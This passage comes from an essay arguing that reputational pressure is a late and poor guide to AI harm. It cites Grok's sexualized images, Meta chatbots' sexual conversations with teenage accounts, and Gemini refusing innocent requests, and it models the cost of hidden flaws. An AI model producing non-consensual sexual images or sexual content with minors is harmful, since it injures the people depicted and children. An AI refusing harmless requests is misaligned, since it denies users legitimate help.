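It can be argued that reputational pressure worked on both xAI and Meta, but late. xAI switched off Grok and later blocked the worst edits, and Meta rewrote its rules and stopped teenagers from using its characters. Microsoft with Tay, Google with Gemini, and Character.AI also acted only after the public had seen the problem. Only Microsoft's refusal and OpenAI's decision came before any harm, and both followed scandals at other companies. Judged by when they acted, xAI and Meta are less unusual than their critics suggest.

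This reply is fair, and it shows that the two companies were not indifferent to public reaction. But reputation was not their only reason to act, because Apple, regulators and a coming trial were also pressing them. The delay also did great harm. At the average rate in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, Grok published more than 1.6 million sexualized images in the six days between the press reports and the paywall. An unknown share showed people who had not consented.

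A company can also correct one problem and leave the underlying danger in place. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, tested a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and found that its safeguards did not work as OpenAI had promised. OpenAI had dropped erotica for adults more than six months earlier, which removed the feature most likely to cause a scandal but did not make the ordinary product safe for teenagers.

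### When offence and harm come apart

A more basic objection to relying on reputation is that public anger is a poor measure of harm. Gemini's inaccurate pictures offended many people but did little lasting damage to anyone, and Alphabet lost about $97 billion in market value in the days after Google withdrew them. Meta's chatbots held sexual conversations with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, but Meta's shares barely moved in August 2025. Share prices are too noisy for an exact comparison, but the larger drop followed the less serious harm.

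Concern for reputation can also lead companies to withhold things that are harmless or even useful. As Altman argued, some adults would have enjoyed ChatGPT's erotica without hurting anyone. They lost it partly because another company's chatbot had made images of strangers undressed. Caution also led Gemini to refuse innocent requests.

Offensive output is still useful as a warning. A company that can't predict what its image generator will draw may also be unable to predict more dangerous behavior, and an embarrassing picture is a relatively harmless way to find that out. But this only works for failures that people can see.

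The inequality shows how this could distort a company's spending. In the worked example, a scandal costs 260. Suppose a filter against embarrassing answers cuts the chance of a scandal from 50% to 10%, which saves the company 40% of 260, or 104. Suppose the model also has a hidden flaw that would do far more harm, such as helping with a weapon if someone asks in an unusual way, and the public has a 1% chance of learning about it. Fixing that flaw saves the company only 1% of 260, or 2.6. If each repair costs 10, a company that cares only about its reputation will buy the filter but won't fix the hidden flaw.

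Outside inspection could change that calculation. If auditors, protected whistleblowers or a duty to report incidents raised the chance of discovery from 1% to 50%, fixing the flaw would save 130, so the company would pay for the repair. Something like this happened at Meta, where romantic conversations with children became a scandal only after someone gave Reuters the company's internal rules.

Even the certainty of being found out after the harm is not enough to deter a company from the worst risks, because it can't lose more than it is worth. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid for the platform at just over $32 million, plus $20 million from Disney for a license to some of the technology and certain legal claims. For a company of that size, causing a billion dollars of damage costs its owners no more than causing a hundred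 million. Somebody with the power to stop the release therefore has to find the danger before it causes harm.
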